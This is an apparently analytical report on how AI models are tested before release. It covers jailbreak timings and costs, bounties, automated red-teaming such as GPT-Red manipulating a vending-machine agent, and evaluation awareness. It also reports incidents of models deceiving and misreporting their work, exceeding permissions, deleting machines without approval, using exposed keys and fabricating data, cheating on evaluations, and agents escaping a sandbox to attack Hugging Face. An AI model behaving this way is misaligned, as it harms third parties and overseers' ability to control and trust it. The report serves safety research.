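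A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made the mistake worse. If people prefer a flattering answer in the moment, testing ten times as many of them gives a more precise estimate of that preference without showing that the preference is the problem. The experts' vague discomfort was better evidence than the A/B test, but OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh it against the test results.

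ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so some of them were bound to bring it terrible ideas or a mental health crisis. They could also compare screenshots in public. One person who gets an overly warm answer may simply be pleased, but the pattern is easy to see when a few hundred such answers appear together. The users who exposed the failure therefore weren't necessarily more perceptive than those in the trial.

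OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and to let some volunteers try new versions early. The volunteers would help most if OpenAI asked what bothered them, not just which answer they preferred.

Testing before release had also failed to prevent problems with Microsoft's Bing Chat two years earlier. The company's own specialists had attacked the chatbot before it opened to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023. Within about a week, Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, had a two-hour conversation in which it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead to answers in a tone it hadn't intended. On 17 February it limited conversations to five questions each.

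Roose found this with two hours, an interest in what the chatbot would say about itself, and no special skill. Microsoft said it could only improve such a product by letting people use it. It could argue that a preview for people on a waiting list was a form of testing, but the distinction between testing and release can't have meant much to the people in those conversations.

### Releases that tests stopped or changed

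OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of testing that caught problems before release. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also exceeded its permissions without checking with the user first.

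The model had improved in other ways, and a user who tried it for an afternoon might well have thought it better than the old one. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less likely to give up on a difficult task, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports. This persistence may be related to the failure, since a model that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something it shouldn't.

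OpenAI's staff were much better placed than a crowd to catch an agent misreporting its work. A tester needs a record of what the agent actually did, and an ordinary user may see only the agent's summary. Staff could also compare the new model with its predecessor on the same tasks, which matters when a failure that already happened occasionally becomes more frequent.

Timing may have influenced the decision. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Jain's stated reason was a bar that the model "didn't quite meet". Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the same model under less political scrutiny. The company planned to keep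 the underlying model and train it further.

Most of the failures that testing catches do not lead companies to cancel a release. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to the model's system card, Anthropic dealt with this mostly by changing the standing instructions for its chat service. Companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, so that fix wouldn't automatically have protected their users. Anthropic said it was also working on the problem in training for later models.

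Outside testers also sometimes catch an agent misbehaving. Anthropic reports that an external partner testing Mythos 5.1, a later version, saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Catching a failure before release doesn't always prevent harm. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test, as Asianet Newsable recounts. OpenAI learned something important about its models, but Hugging Face bore some of the harm. Unlike a chatbot that gives a bad answer in a test, an agent that can reach the internet can cause real damage while the developer is still finding out whether it is safe.

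### How long outside testers get

The UK institute had a few days with Fable, which is unusually short compared with earlier models but not with recent ones. OpenAI's outside experts had about seven months with GPT-4 before its release. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that some testers of the company's o3 model were getting less than a week. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers had found some of that model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

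A short testing window is most likely to miss failures that take sustained work to find. Suppose a team needs ten working days on average to find a certain jailbreak, with the same chance of success each day. The team would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding it within three days, and about a 95 per cent chance within 30. The early days are probably less productive than this calculation assumes, because people have to learn how a new system behaves. The institute had to do this with Fable, and Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an attack from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version.

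Testers also have to find failures early enough for the company to fix them before launch. Anthropic gives its bounty results as of 5 June, four days before launch. If a universal jailbreak had turned up that day, the company would have had to rush a change to the classifiers or delay the launch. Anthropic later took less than three weeks to build, test and agree on a new classifier for Amazon's much narrower finding.

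The drawback of starting earlier is that the safeguards may change before launch. The obvious solution is to test early versions for a long period, test the final version for a shorter one, and launch only after the second period ends.

After the shutdown, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Government testers would get the safeguards as well as the model, and Anthropic's staff would work alongside them. In its post, Anthropic didn't promise a minimum number of days for testing, or early access for private testers. It also hasn't said it would wait for testers to finish before releasing a model, which would have helped the UK institute most in June.

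### Why these cases don't give a catch rate

Adding up the cases would not show how often testing catches a serious failure, because the public hears about most of the serious misses and few of the catches. A developer that finds and fixes a dangerous fault before release has little reason to announce it, but if the same fault reaches the public, people post screenshots.

Suppose testing catches 90 of 100 serious failures. The company publishes five of the catches, and all ten misses make the news. The public record then contains five catches and ten misses, so testing seems to catch a third of serious failures when it actually catches 90 per cent. A company whose testing caught only five of 15 would have the same public record if it published all five and its ten misses made the news.

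The distortion depends on how much likelier a miss is to become public than a catch:

public catches ÷ public misses = (all catches ÷ all misses) × (share of catches published ÷ share of misses made public)

In the example, testing catches 90 failures for every 10 it misses. The company publishes only 5 of those 90 catches, while all 10 misses become public, so the public record shows one catch for every two misses. Nobody outside the company knows what share of catches and misses becomes public, and without those shares the record is compatible with almost any true catch rate.

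The bias can also run the other way. Some misses never become public because users don't recognise them, or because the only person who knows about a jailbreak wants to keep using it. Companies may also want to publicise a catch that makes them look responsible. GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation became public partly because people were expecting the model. If OpenAI had dropped it six months earlier, before anyone outside the company knew about it, newspapers might never have reported it.

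Deciding what counts as a catch is also difficult. The UK institute found weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before launch, Anthropic reported them, and the release went ahead. The testers had done their job, but someone who counts only failures that were fixed before release, or only those that required government intervention, would record a miss. With GPT-4o, a few experts sensed a problem but couldn't name it, which is perhaps a partial catch.

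A developer could roughly estimate the share of serious failures it caught before release. Six months after a release, it could list every serious failure known by then and count how many it had known about on launch day and how many it had fixed. The list would leave out failures that nobody had found, so the estimate would be somewhat too high. The developer would also need to use the same threshold for "serious" before and after launch, and an outsider with access to its internal records would need to check that it hadn't changed the threshold.

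## Small expert teams and automated search compared with crowds

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have found universal jailbreaks within hours, while bounties with hundreds of participants have run for more than 1,000 hours without producing one. This is limited evidence that skill matters far more than numbers, because the specialists attacked different models, sometimes with inside information about the safeguards, and their jailbreaks had to meet a different standard. Developers now also use AI models to look for failures, on a scale that no group of people could match.

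### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak made the model give forbidden answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without independent confirmation that it had fixed the most serious known jailbreak. Other outside testers had also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious ones the company had verified. Safeguards that stop those attacks may still not stop AISI's.

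For the three GPT-5.6 models, released in July, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again, in repeated rounds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The jailbroken model also seemed as skilled as before on public hacking tests, whereas some jailbreaks impair a model so much that its answers are of little use to an attacker.

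Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the models for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. Someone who read only about the private organisations would probably think the safeguards had no known weaknesses.

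OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds of testing AISI did or how long each one took, so outsiders can't tell whether jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. A round that took much longer than the last, or one in which the experts found nothing, would have suggested that they were. Repeat finds would have suggested that the experts were running out of new jailbreaks, but their absence didn't show the opposite, because OpenAI tried to block each jailbreak before the next round.

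### How much expert time a jailbreak takes

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But in some systems they had become much harder to find. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

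| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |

The fortyfold increase comes from only two systems, and other pairs would have given very different results. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) said that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. On one model, AISI's experts needed about five hours for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The increase therefore shows what developers can achieve where they concentrate their effort, but it doesn't measure the overall safety of their models.

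AISI's experts also get better. Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defences improve, attackers develop more sophisticated methods. If the experts have become twice as fast, a system that takes them six hours today would once have taken twelve. GPT-5.5's six hours is therefore not evidence that safeguards stopped improving after the seven-hour system, and that test covered cyberattacks rather than biology.

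### Why six hours and 1,000 hours are not comparable

Anthropic's public bounty before the launch of Claude Fable 5 took about 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The first bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers took an estimated 4,720 hours and also had no winner. Hours are a poor measure of how productive AISI's experts were compared with these crowds, even though the two totals are about 170 and nearly 800 times the six hours AISI spent on GPT-5.5.

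Neither crowd attacked an OpenAI model. The first classifier bounty tested an unusually strict prototype, and its questions were about weapons, not hacking. On the model that Davies described, biological requests took 30 times as long as other harmful ones. If the bounty's questions also took 30 times as long as cyber requests, AISI's six hours would correspond to 180.

AISI also had much more information when it tested GPT-5.6 than participants had in the Fable 5 bounty. It could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of the rules and find out immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI says real attackers wouldn't have this information. Anthropic also restricted how the bounty participants could attack.

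The definition of a "universal" jailbreak varies between tests. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on all the cyber requests OpenAI had provided. OpenAI first asked the private organisations testing GPT-5.6 for a jailbreak that worked on multiple examples, then checked the candidates on longer hacking tasks. Anthropic's classifier bounty required detailed answers to all ten questions, so a jailbreak that produced detailed answers to only seven would have failed there but might have passed OpenAI's initial check.

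The hours also measure different things, because the bounty totals include the time of everyone who failed, while AISI's six hours is the time it took to develop the attack that worked. If ten experts had each worked for six hours and only one had succeeded, a bounty would have recorded 60 hours. Experts also bring methods from earlier projects. OpenAI says its regular red-teamers build up knowledge over many launches.

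Active participants in the first classifier bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, more than four times as long as AISI needed for GPT-5.5, so lack of time per person doesn't explain the difference. The participants must have had a harder target, less skill or less information, and probably all three.

The closest to a fair comparison is Fable 5, on which AISI's experts made progress within hours and the private bounty found nothing. This supports the case for expertise, but the bounty participants worked under restrictions. To separate the effects of skill and access, a developer would have to let experts and amateurs attack the same version of a model, and give the same testers both kinds of access.

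### Searching for a planted fault

With a real model, nobody knows how many failures the testers missed. Researchers can avoid this problem with an auditing game, in which they train a fault into a model and ask other people to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran one in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had trained into a model. In December of that year, AISI used another to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

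In an auditing game, researchers plant faults in a model, so they know when a team has missed something, whereas a bounty with no winner doesn't show whether there was anything to find. If researchers planted 20 faults and a team found 15, it would have missed a quarter of them. Developers could use auditing games to compare a small team with a crowd, or to find out whether access to a model's weights and training data helps testers find faults.

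Testing whether access affects a team's success would require many teams. If one team out of five fails, there is a one-in-five chance that it is the team with the least access, even if access makes no difference. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so a team that finds 75 per cent of the planted faults won't necessarily find 75 per cent of the others.

### Automated search

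OpenAI used several automated methods to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The search took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak from the search on a set of hacking tasks.

With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks and the ordinary model solved 83.6 per cent, so the jailbreak hardly affected the model's skill. With blocking on, an attacker using the jailbreak completed 10.0 per cent of the tasks in the first internal tests, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

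The search helped OpenAI find and close a serious gap, but the zero result applies only to that one jailbreak. AISI found others in every round of its own tests, so 80 years of computing time did not remove the need for a few hours of expert work.

OpenAI uses a different system to find prompt injections. Its paper *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack by competing against other models. It earned a reward for making a defending model fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT‑Red had to find new attacks.

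OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in a copy of Gray Swan's prompt injection competition. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13 per cent.

The company doesn't say how many people took part, how long they had or how many attempts each side made, so GPT-Red could have achieved its result just by making more attempts. If every attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, whether a person or GPT-Red made it, seven attempts per scenario would break about 13 per cent of the scenarios, and 90 attempts would break about 84 per cent.

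GPT-Red's training probably helped as well. In ten scenarios where the aim was to steal data from a coding agent, it succeeded more often than an ordinary GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had told to attack, and it used fewer tokens. But being able to try more often is an advantage even without extra skill. People get tired and their time is expensive, and OpenAI says they can't produce the volume and variety of attacks needed to train a model to resist attacks.

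OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a system in real use, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

In 2024, OpenAI said that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. This is less true now, at least for prompt injection. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1. These attacks succeed less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models.

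### Testing against a familiar attacker

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and Sol now fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user writes the hostile instructions. A model trained on one attacker's attacks should do well against that attacker, so its performance against other attackers matters more.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a larger improvement in automated tests than against attacks drawn from competitions. Astra succeeded Sol as OpenAI's flagship and also trained against GPT-Red. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect prompt injection, the failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, about an 18-fold improvement. Gray Swan then tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success fell from 27.0 per cent for Sol to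 8.5 per cent for Astra, about a threefold improvement.

The two tests use different scenarios and count attempts differently. But if each attempt had the same chance of success, the improvement per attempt on Gray Swan's attacks would be about 3.5-fold, still far below 18-fold. Both tests suggest that Astra is safer, but results from OpenAI's own attacker seem to overstate the improvement. Attacks from an outside competition are valuable partly because the developer didn't design them.

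As a precaution against this problem, OpenAI generated half of the prompts for one set of jailbreak tests with an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Classifiers, another layer of protection, might have blocked some of the remaining 8.5 per cent. But these are the developer's own tests, so the result can't replace a jailbreak attempt by AISI or another outside team.

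### The price of a jailbreak

Expert hours and GPU-hours are hard to compare, so FAR.AI, the non-profit that tests models for developers, estimates costs in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known types of attack, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

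| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

FAR.AI published these results on 29 July, less than three weeks after the release of GPT-5.6. They seem to conflict with those of AISI, which found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests, often within hours. If an expert charged $200 an hour, ten hours of work would cost $2,000, a seventh of FAR.AI's lower limit for Sol.

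Both results can be correct. FAR.AI estimated the cost for a low-effort attacker using its toolkit, whereas AISI's experts developed their own attacks and had inside information about the safeguards. OpenAI had also worked to block AISI's jailbreaks before launch. FAR.AI acknowledges that a skilled attacker would probably find many more ways past the safeguards, and that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. It also withheld some attacks. The $14,000 is therefore best read as a minimum for someone who relies on the toolkit, and other attackers might spend less.

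The budget is also small compared with what a large organisation can afford. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost $700,000, or 50 times as much, which a government could easily afford.

At these prices, a developer wouldn't need a crowd to find the problems in the two weakest models. One person with $58 and the toolkit could break Grok 4.5. Some of the attacks that worked used components that FAR.AI says anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Against the two strongest models, a thousand people running the same toolkit would mostly repeat each other's failed attacks. A crowd would be more likely to help if some members had ideas that weren't in the toolkit.

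FAR.AI gets more attention when it finds large differences between models, and it wants developers to adopt a minimum standard that it wrote. But it applied the same test to all four models, so its ranking is more reliable than a comparison of separate bounties. Its results are less reliable as a guide to how much it would cost a real attacker to break each model.

### What people find that machines miss

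Automated attackers need someone to define success before they start. GPT-Red can learn to steal data because a program can check whether the data left the system, but nobody can write a check for a failure they haven't thought of. According to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), outside red-teamers who tried GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. People would notice this immediately, but an automated search for weapons advice would not detect it.

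Experts also notice things they weren't looking for. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own, but the model cheated so often that METR didn't consider the result a robust measure of its abilities. In another evaluation, AISI gave GPT-5.6 an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at the institute. Both organisations relied on automated tests, but people had to recognise that the model's behaviour mattered more than its score.

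Testing increasingly combines human experts with automated methods. The four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 used both. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Specialists had to invent the technique, and a count of GPU-hours would not include the time that took.

Automated testing can now do part of the work of a crowd of ordinary users. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who had allowed it to use their data, and had Sol rewrite the last reply in each. OpenAI then labelled the new replies automatically to estimate how often Sol would break its content rules. It predicted, for example, that 8.6 out of every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy.

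When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's real conversations, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The simulation also predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. OpenAI judged the increase acceptable because the rate was still low.

A crowd would struggle to detect such a small change because a weekend event produces far fewer conversations than OpenAI can replay. Participants in the 2023 DEF CON competition sent about 82,000 messages. If they had behaved like ordinary users, they would have received about 41 such replies at the old rate and 57 at the new one. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in ten, so organisers couldn't be confident that anything had changed.

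This method still depends on people, because the conversations come from real users with their own languages, problems and ways of writing. It also checks only for kinds of content that OpenAI already knows to label. Because the new model writes only the last reply, the simulation can miss conversations that go wrong gradually, as Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing did. A new feature such as GPT-4o's speech would have no past conversations to replay.

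## What a tester count leaves out

Companies have good reasons to publish how many people tested a model, but some of the most serious failures would stay hidden from any number of outside testers. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, or do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. Other harms take weeks of use to develop, or arrive with an update after testing ends.

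### The case for publishing the number

Outsiders have less reason than employees to play down a problem. Feffer and colleagues warn that conflicting interests may keep a company's own red team from ever recommending that it block a release. They also cite a survey of people at companies trying to build human-level AI, in which 98 per cent at least somewhat agreed that developers should hire outside red teams before deploying powerful models.

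Outsiders also find problems that nobody had planned to look for. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. In *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, Rai describes a more recent example from a bug bounty. Hacktron AI, a security start-up, used Anthropic's Claude to help it get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository. The flaws were in ordinary software rather than in a model, but OpenAI's security staff had overlooked them.

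A published number is also more useful than a promise of "extensive testing" because it can be proven wrong. If a company claims 500 testers, a regulator can ask for the logs. Low numbers are especially informative, because three people can't cover many languages or professions, however skilled they are.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting the samples in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test. OpenAI published several such results for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, Sol mentioned a possible test of its alignment in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. In AISI's tests of whether Sol would sabotage safety research, the figure was 3.2 per cent when it started from scratch and 9 per cent when it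 took over work in which sabotage had already begun. Sol was five times as likely to mention a test in Apollo's scenarios as in the first of AISI's, so awareness depends heavily on how the test looks.

The drop from 43 to 16 per cent could mean that the model is less aware of tests, or that its awareness has become harder to see. OpenAI, by contrast, found slightly more "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, in Sol than in GPT-5.5. Sol was also better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, it did so in 1.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. That is still rare, but the more control models have over their reasoning, the less we can learn from counts of test awareness and metagaming.

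More testers can sometimes make up for evaluation awareness. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in a random 16 per cent of test conversations. Testers then need about 19 per cent more conversations to have the same chance of finding a failure. If it suspects a test in 43 per cent of conversations, they need about 75 per cent more.

Whether a model treats a task as a test depends partly on the task. OpenAI found much more metagaming in some tests than in others, particularly in impossible coding tasks. If a failure can occur only in a situation that always looks like a test, a model that avoids the failure in apparent tests won't show it, however many people are testing.

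A model can also be wrong about the test it is in. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, Sol completely misunderstood the purpose in about 70 per cent of samples. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes nothing around it is real, and the test then makes it look worse than it is.

Crowd testers are probably harder for a model to recognise as testers, because someone chatting from home looks much like any other user. OpenAI gets a similar benefit from replaying real conversations with a new model, and found almost no metagaming when it did. For coding agents, it simulated the surrounding tools and asked Sol to tell the real session from the simulated one. Sol chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, not far from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Realistic tests like these probably reduce evaluation awareness more than extra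 testers would. They are less useful for rare and dramatic situations, which testers usually have to stage.

### Failures before outsiders have access

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents with reduced safeguards when the agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. Rai reports that they used an internal software repository as a message board and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. One agent found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, and the agents later ran code on the company's servers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

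Outside testers with a chat window couldn't have found this because they had no access to the agents, and testing a single agent wouldn't have shown hundreds of them working together. Even OpenAI was slow to notice. Its technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

The harm also came from testing itself, so more tests of this kind could have made it more likely. If each internal hacking test with reduced safeguards had a 1 in 500 chance of ending in a serious escape, a programme of 200 such tests would have about a 33 per cent chance of at least one. Better isolation and closer monitoring while the agents were running would have helped most, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened both.

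In September, OpenAI disclosed six more examples of misbehaviour from the previous six months of training and evaluation. In one, a model found an exposed key to an online service, used it without permission, and then made up data when it couldn't get the figures it needed. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI warned against using these examples to judge how often models misbehave, since it had picked individual incidents.

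Employees can run into such failures before outsiders do. OpenAI describes a case in which someone authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them, so it substituted three others without approval, stopped the programs running on them and force-deleted working files. It later wrote that someone's unsaved work might be gone. Through monitoring, OpenAI found that Sol took actions this serious more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rate remained low.

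A few outsiders working inside the company might catch some of this earlier, which is the aim of OpenAI's embedded assessments. Four organisations with access to training and internal use barely increase a tester count, but they could learn more about this kind of failure than thousands of people who receive the finished product.

### Harm that takes weeks

Some harm builds up gradually. A lonely person might come to rely on a chatbot and stop seeing friends, or a series of flattering answers might convince someone that a bad idea is a good one. Each answer could look harmless on its own, so a tester would have nothing to submit.

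The crowd sessions that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted about 30 to 50 minutes per task. At DEF CON in 2023, 2,244 people had at least 50 minutes each with the models, or about 1,870 hours in total. If 67 people used a chatbot for an hour a day, they would spend about the same total time in four weeks, but only their testing could reveal a harm that takes four weeks to appear.

Even 67 people would be too few to detect most harms of this kind. If a harm affected 1 in 200 users, there would be only a 29 per cent chance that any of the 67 experienced it. Researchers would also need a comparison group, because some people become isolated without using a chatbot. If 1 in 400 people would have had the same problem anyway, a trial would need about 9,400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A large number of participants would help here, but only if the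 researchers followed them for weeks.

OpenAI tries to approximate prolonged use with simulated users who hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model. It checks every reply, not just the last, which should catch some conversations that go wrong gradually. But one long conversation is very different from a month of daily use. The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policy, so a conversation in which every reply complies gets a perfect score even if it would have left a real person worse off.

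Developers can look for harms that develop slowly after release, when they have millions of users to follow, but by then those users are already exposed. Developers also have to ask users how they are, because someone who is becoming dependent may look like a satisfied customer in the usage data.

### Changes after the test

A tester count applies only to the versions people tested, and developers keep changing their models and safeguards. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 system card that scores for older models may differ from those published at launch, because it uses recent versions of those models. It also launched GPT-5.6 with cautious safeguards and planned to make them less disruptive for harmless users over time. That is sensible, but a classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests may also let through an attack it blocked during testing.

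Suppose a developer adjusts its safeguards every two weeks, and each change has a 5 per cent chance of opening a serious new gap. After six months and 13 changes, the chance of at least one new gap is about 49 per cent, however many people tested the launch version.

Developers have to decide which of these changes deserve new testing. According to CSET, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a full risk assessment before a developer releases a new model with systemic risks or significantly updates an existing one. Developers may not know beforehand whether an update is significant, as with the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

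A test of one version can also be a poor guide to others on sale at the same time. The GPT-5.6 family has three models, and only the larger two, Sol and Terra, have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity. Approved security and biology researchers can get versions with fewer restrictions. If a company announced one tester count for the whole family, customers wouldn't know how many people had tested the model they were buying.

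### When the number becomes the goal

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A tester count is an easy target because short sessions with volunteers or low-paid workers raise it cheaply.

A company with $100,000 to spend on testing could pay 8,000 people $15 an hour for 50 minutes each, or ten experts $200 an hour for 50 hours each. The crowd would be better at finding mistakes that ordinary people might run into, and the experts would be better at finding a difficult jailbreak. A company that wanted to report an impressive number of testers would choose the crowd even if a jailbreak was its main worry.

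Short sessions push testers towards failures that are easy to produce, so if a company doubles the number of testers without giving each one more time, it mostly gets more of the same failures.

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. None of the six exercises they reviewed led a company to hold back a model, and the organisers of only three published specific examples of harmful behaviour. The reports often didn't detail how developers had reduced the risks, so readers couldn't tell whether the red teaming had made the models safer. The researchers concluded from these cases, and from public comments to the US government, that talk of red teaming did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution.

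The best reply to the charge that red teaming is security theatre comes from Feffer and colleagues' own evidence. In all six of their cases, red teaming found harmful behaviour that other methods had missed, which theatre wouldn't have done. They accept that red teaming is useful and that companies may do it well in private, but they object to treating a vague activity as proof of safety.

Later events have weakened part of the argument. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its tests, so testing can stop a launch. OpenAI also published AISI's finding that GPT-5.6's safeguards had failed in every round. A company interested only in reassurance would have left that out. But OpenAI's own staff ran the Astra tests, and the company released GPT-5.6 despite AISI's jailbreaks. Neither case is evidence that having more outside testers makes a release safer.

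### What the European code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for the most advanced models. The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

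The code requires an "adequate number" of independent outside evaluators after release, but gives no minimum. It is much more specific about their access, which should be free and include the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning of both where available. A company can't train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Outside testers whom OpenAI invites before a release have less freedom, because the company has to approve what they publish.

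Under an appendix reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, outside evaluators should also take part before release. Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are testing. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for evaluating most risks. The four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 had more than a month, but AISI had only a few days with Claude Fable 5.

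A company doesn't need outside evaluators before release if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The think tank interface argues for allowing only the second exception, after a four-week search. It also wants the EU to accredit evaluators, which would clarify what "adequately qualified" means.

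Companies have to report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, what access and resources they gave evaluators. The regulator will get much of the information that a tester count leaves out, but customers will still have only the count unless companies publish that information too.

### What to publish beside the count

Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for red-teaming exercises, including who took part, which version they tested and what resources they had. A developer could answer the most important ones in a short table. Here is an invented example of two companies, each testing its own model:

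| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Testers announced | 1,000 | 40 |
| Active testers | 300 | 40 |
| Active hours | 2,400 | 1,600 |
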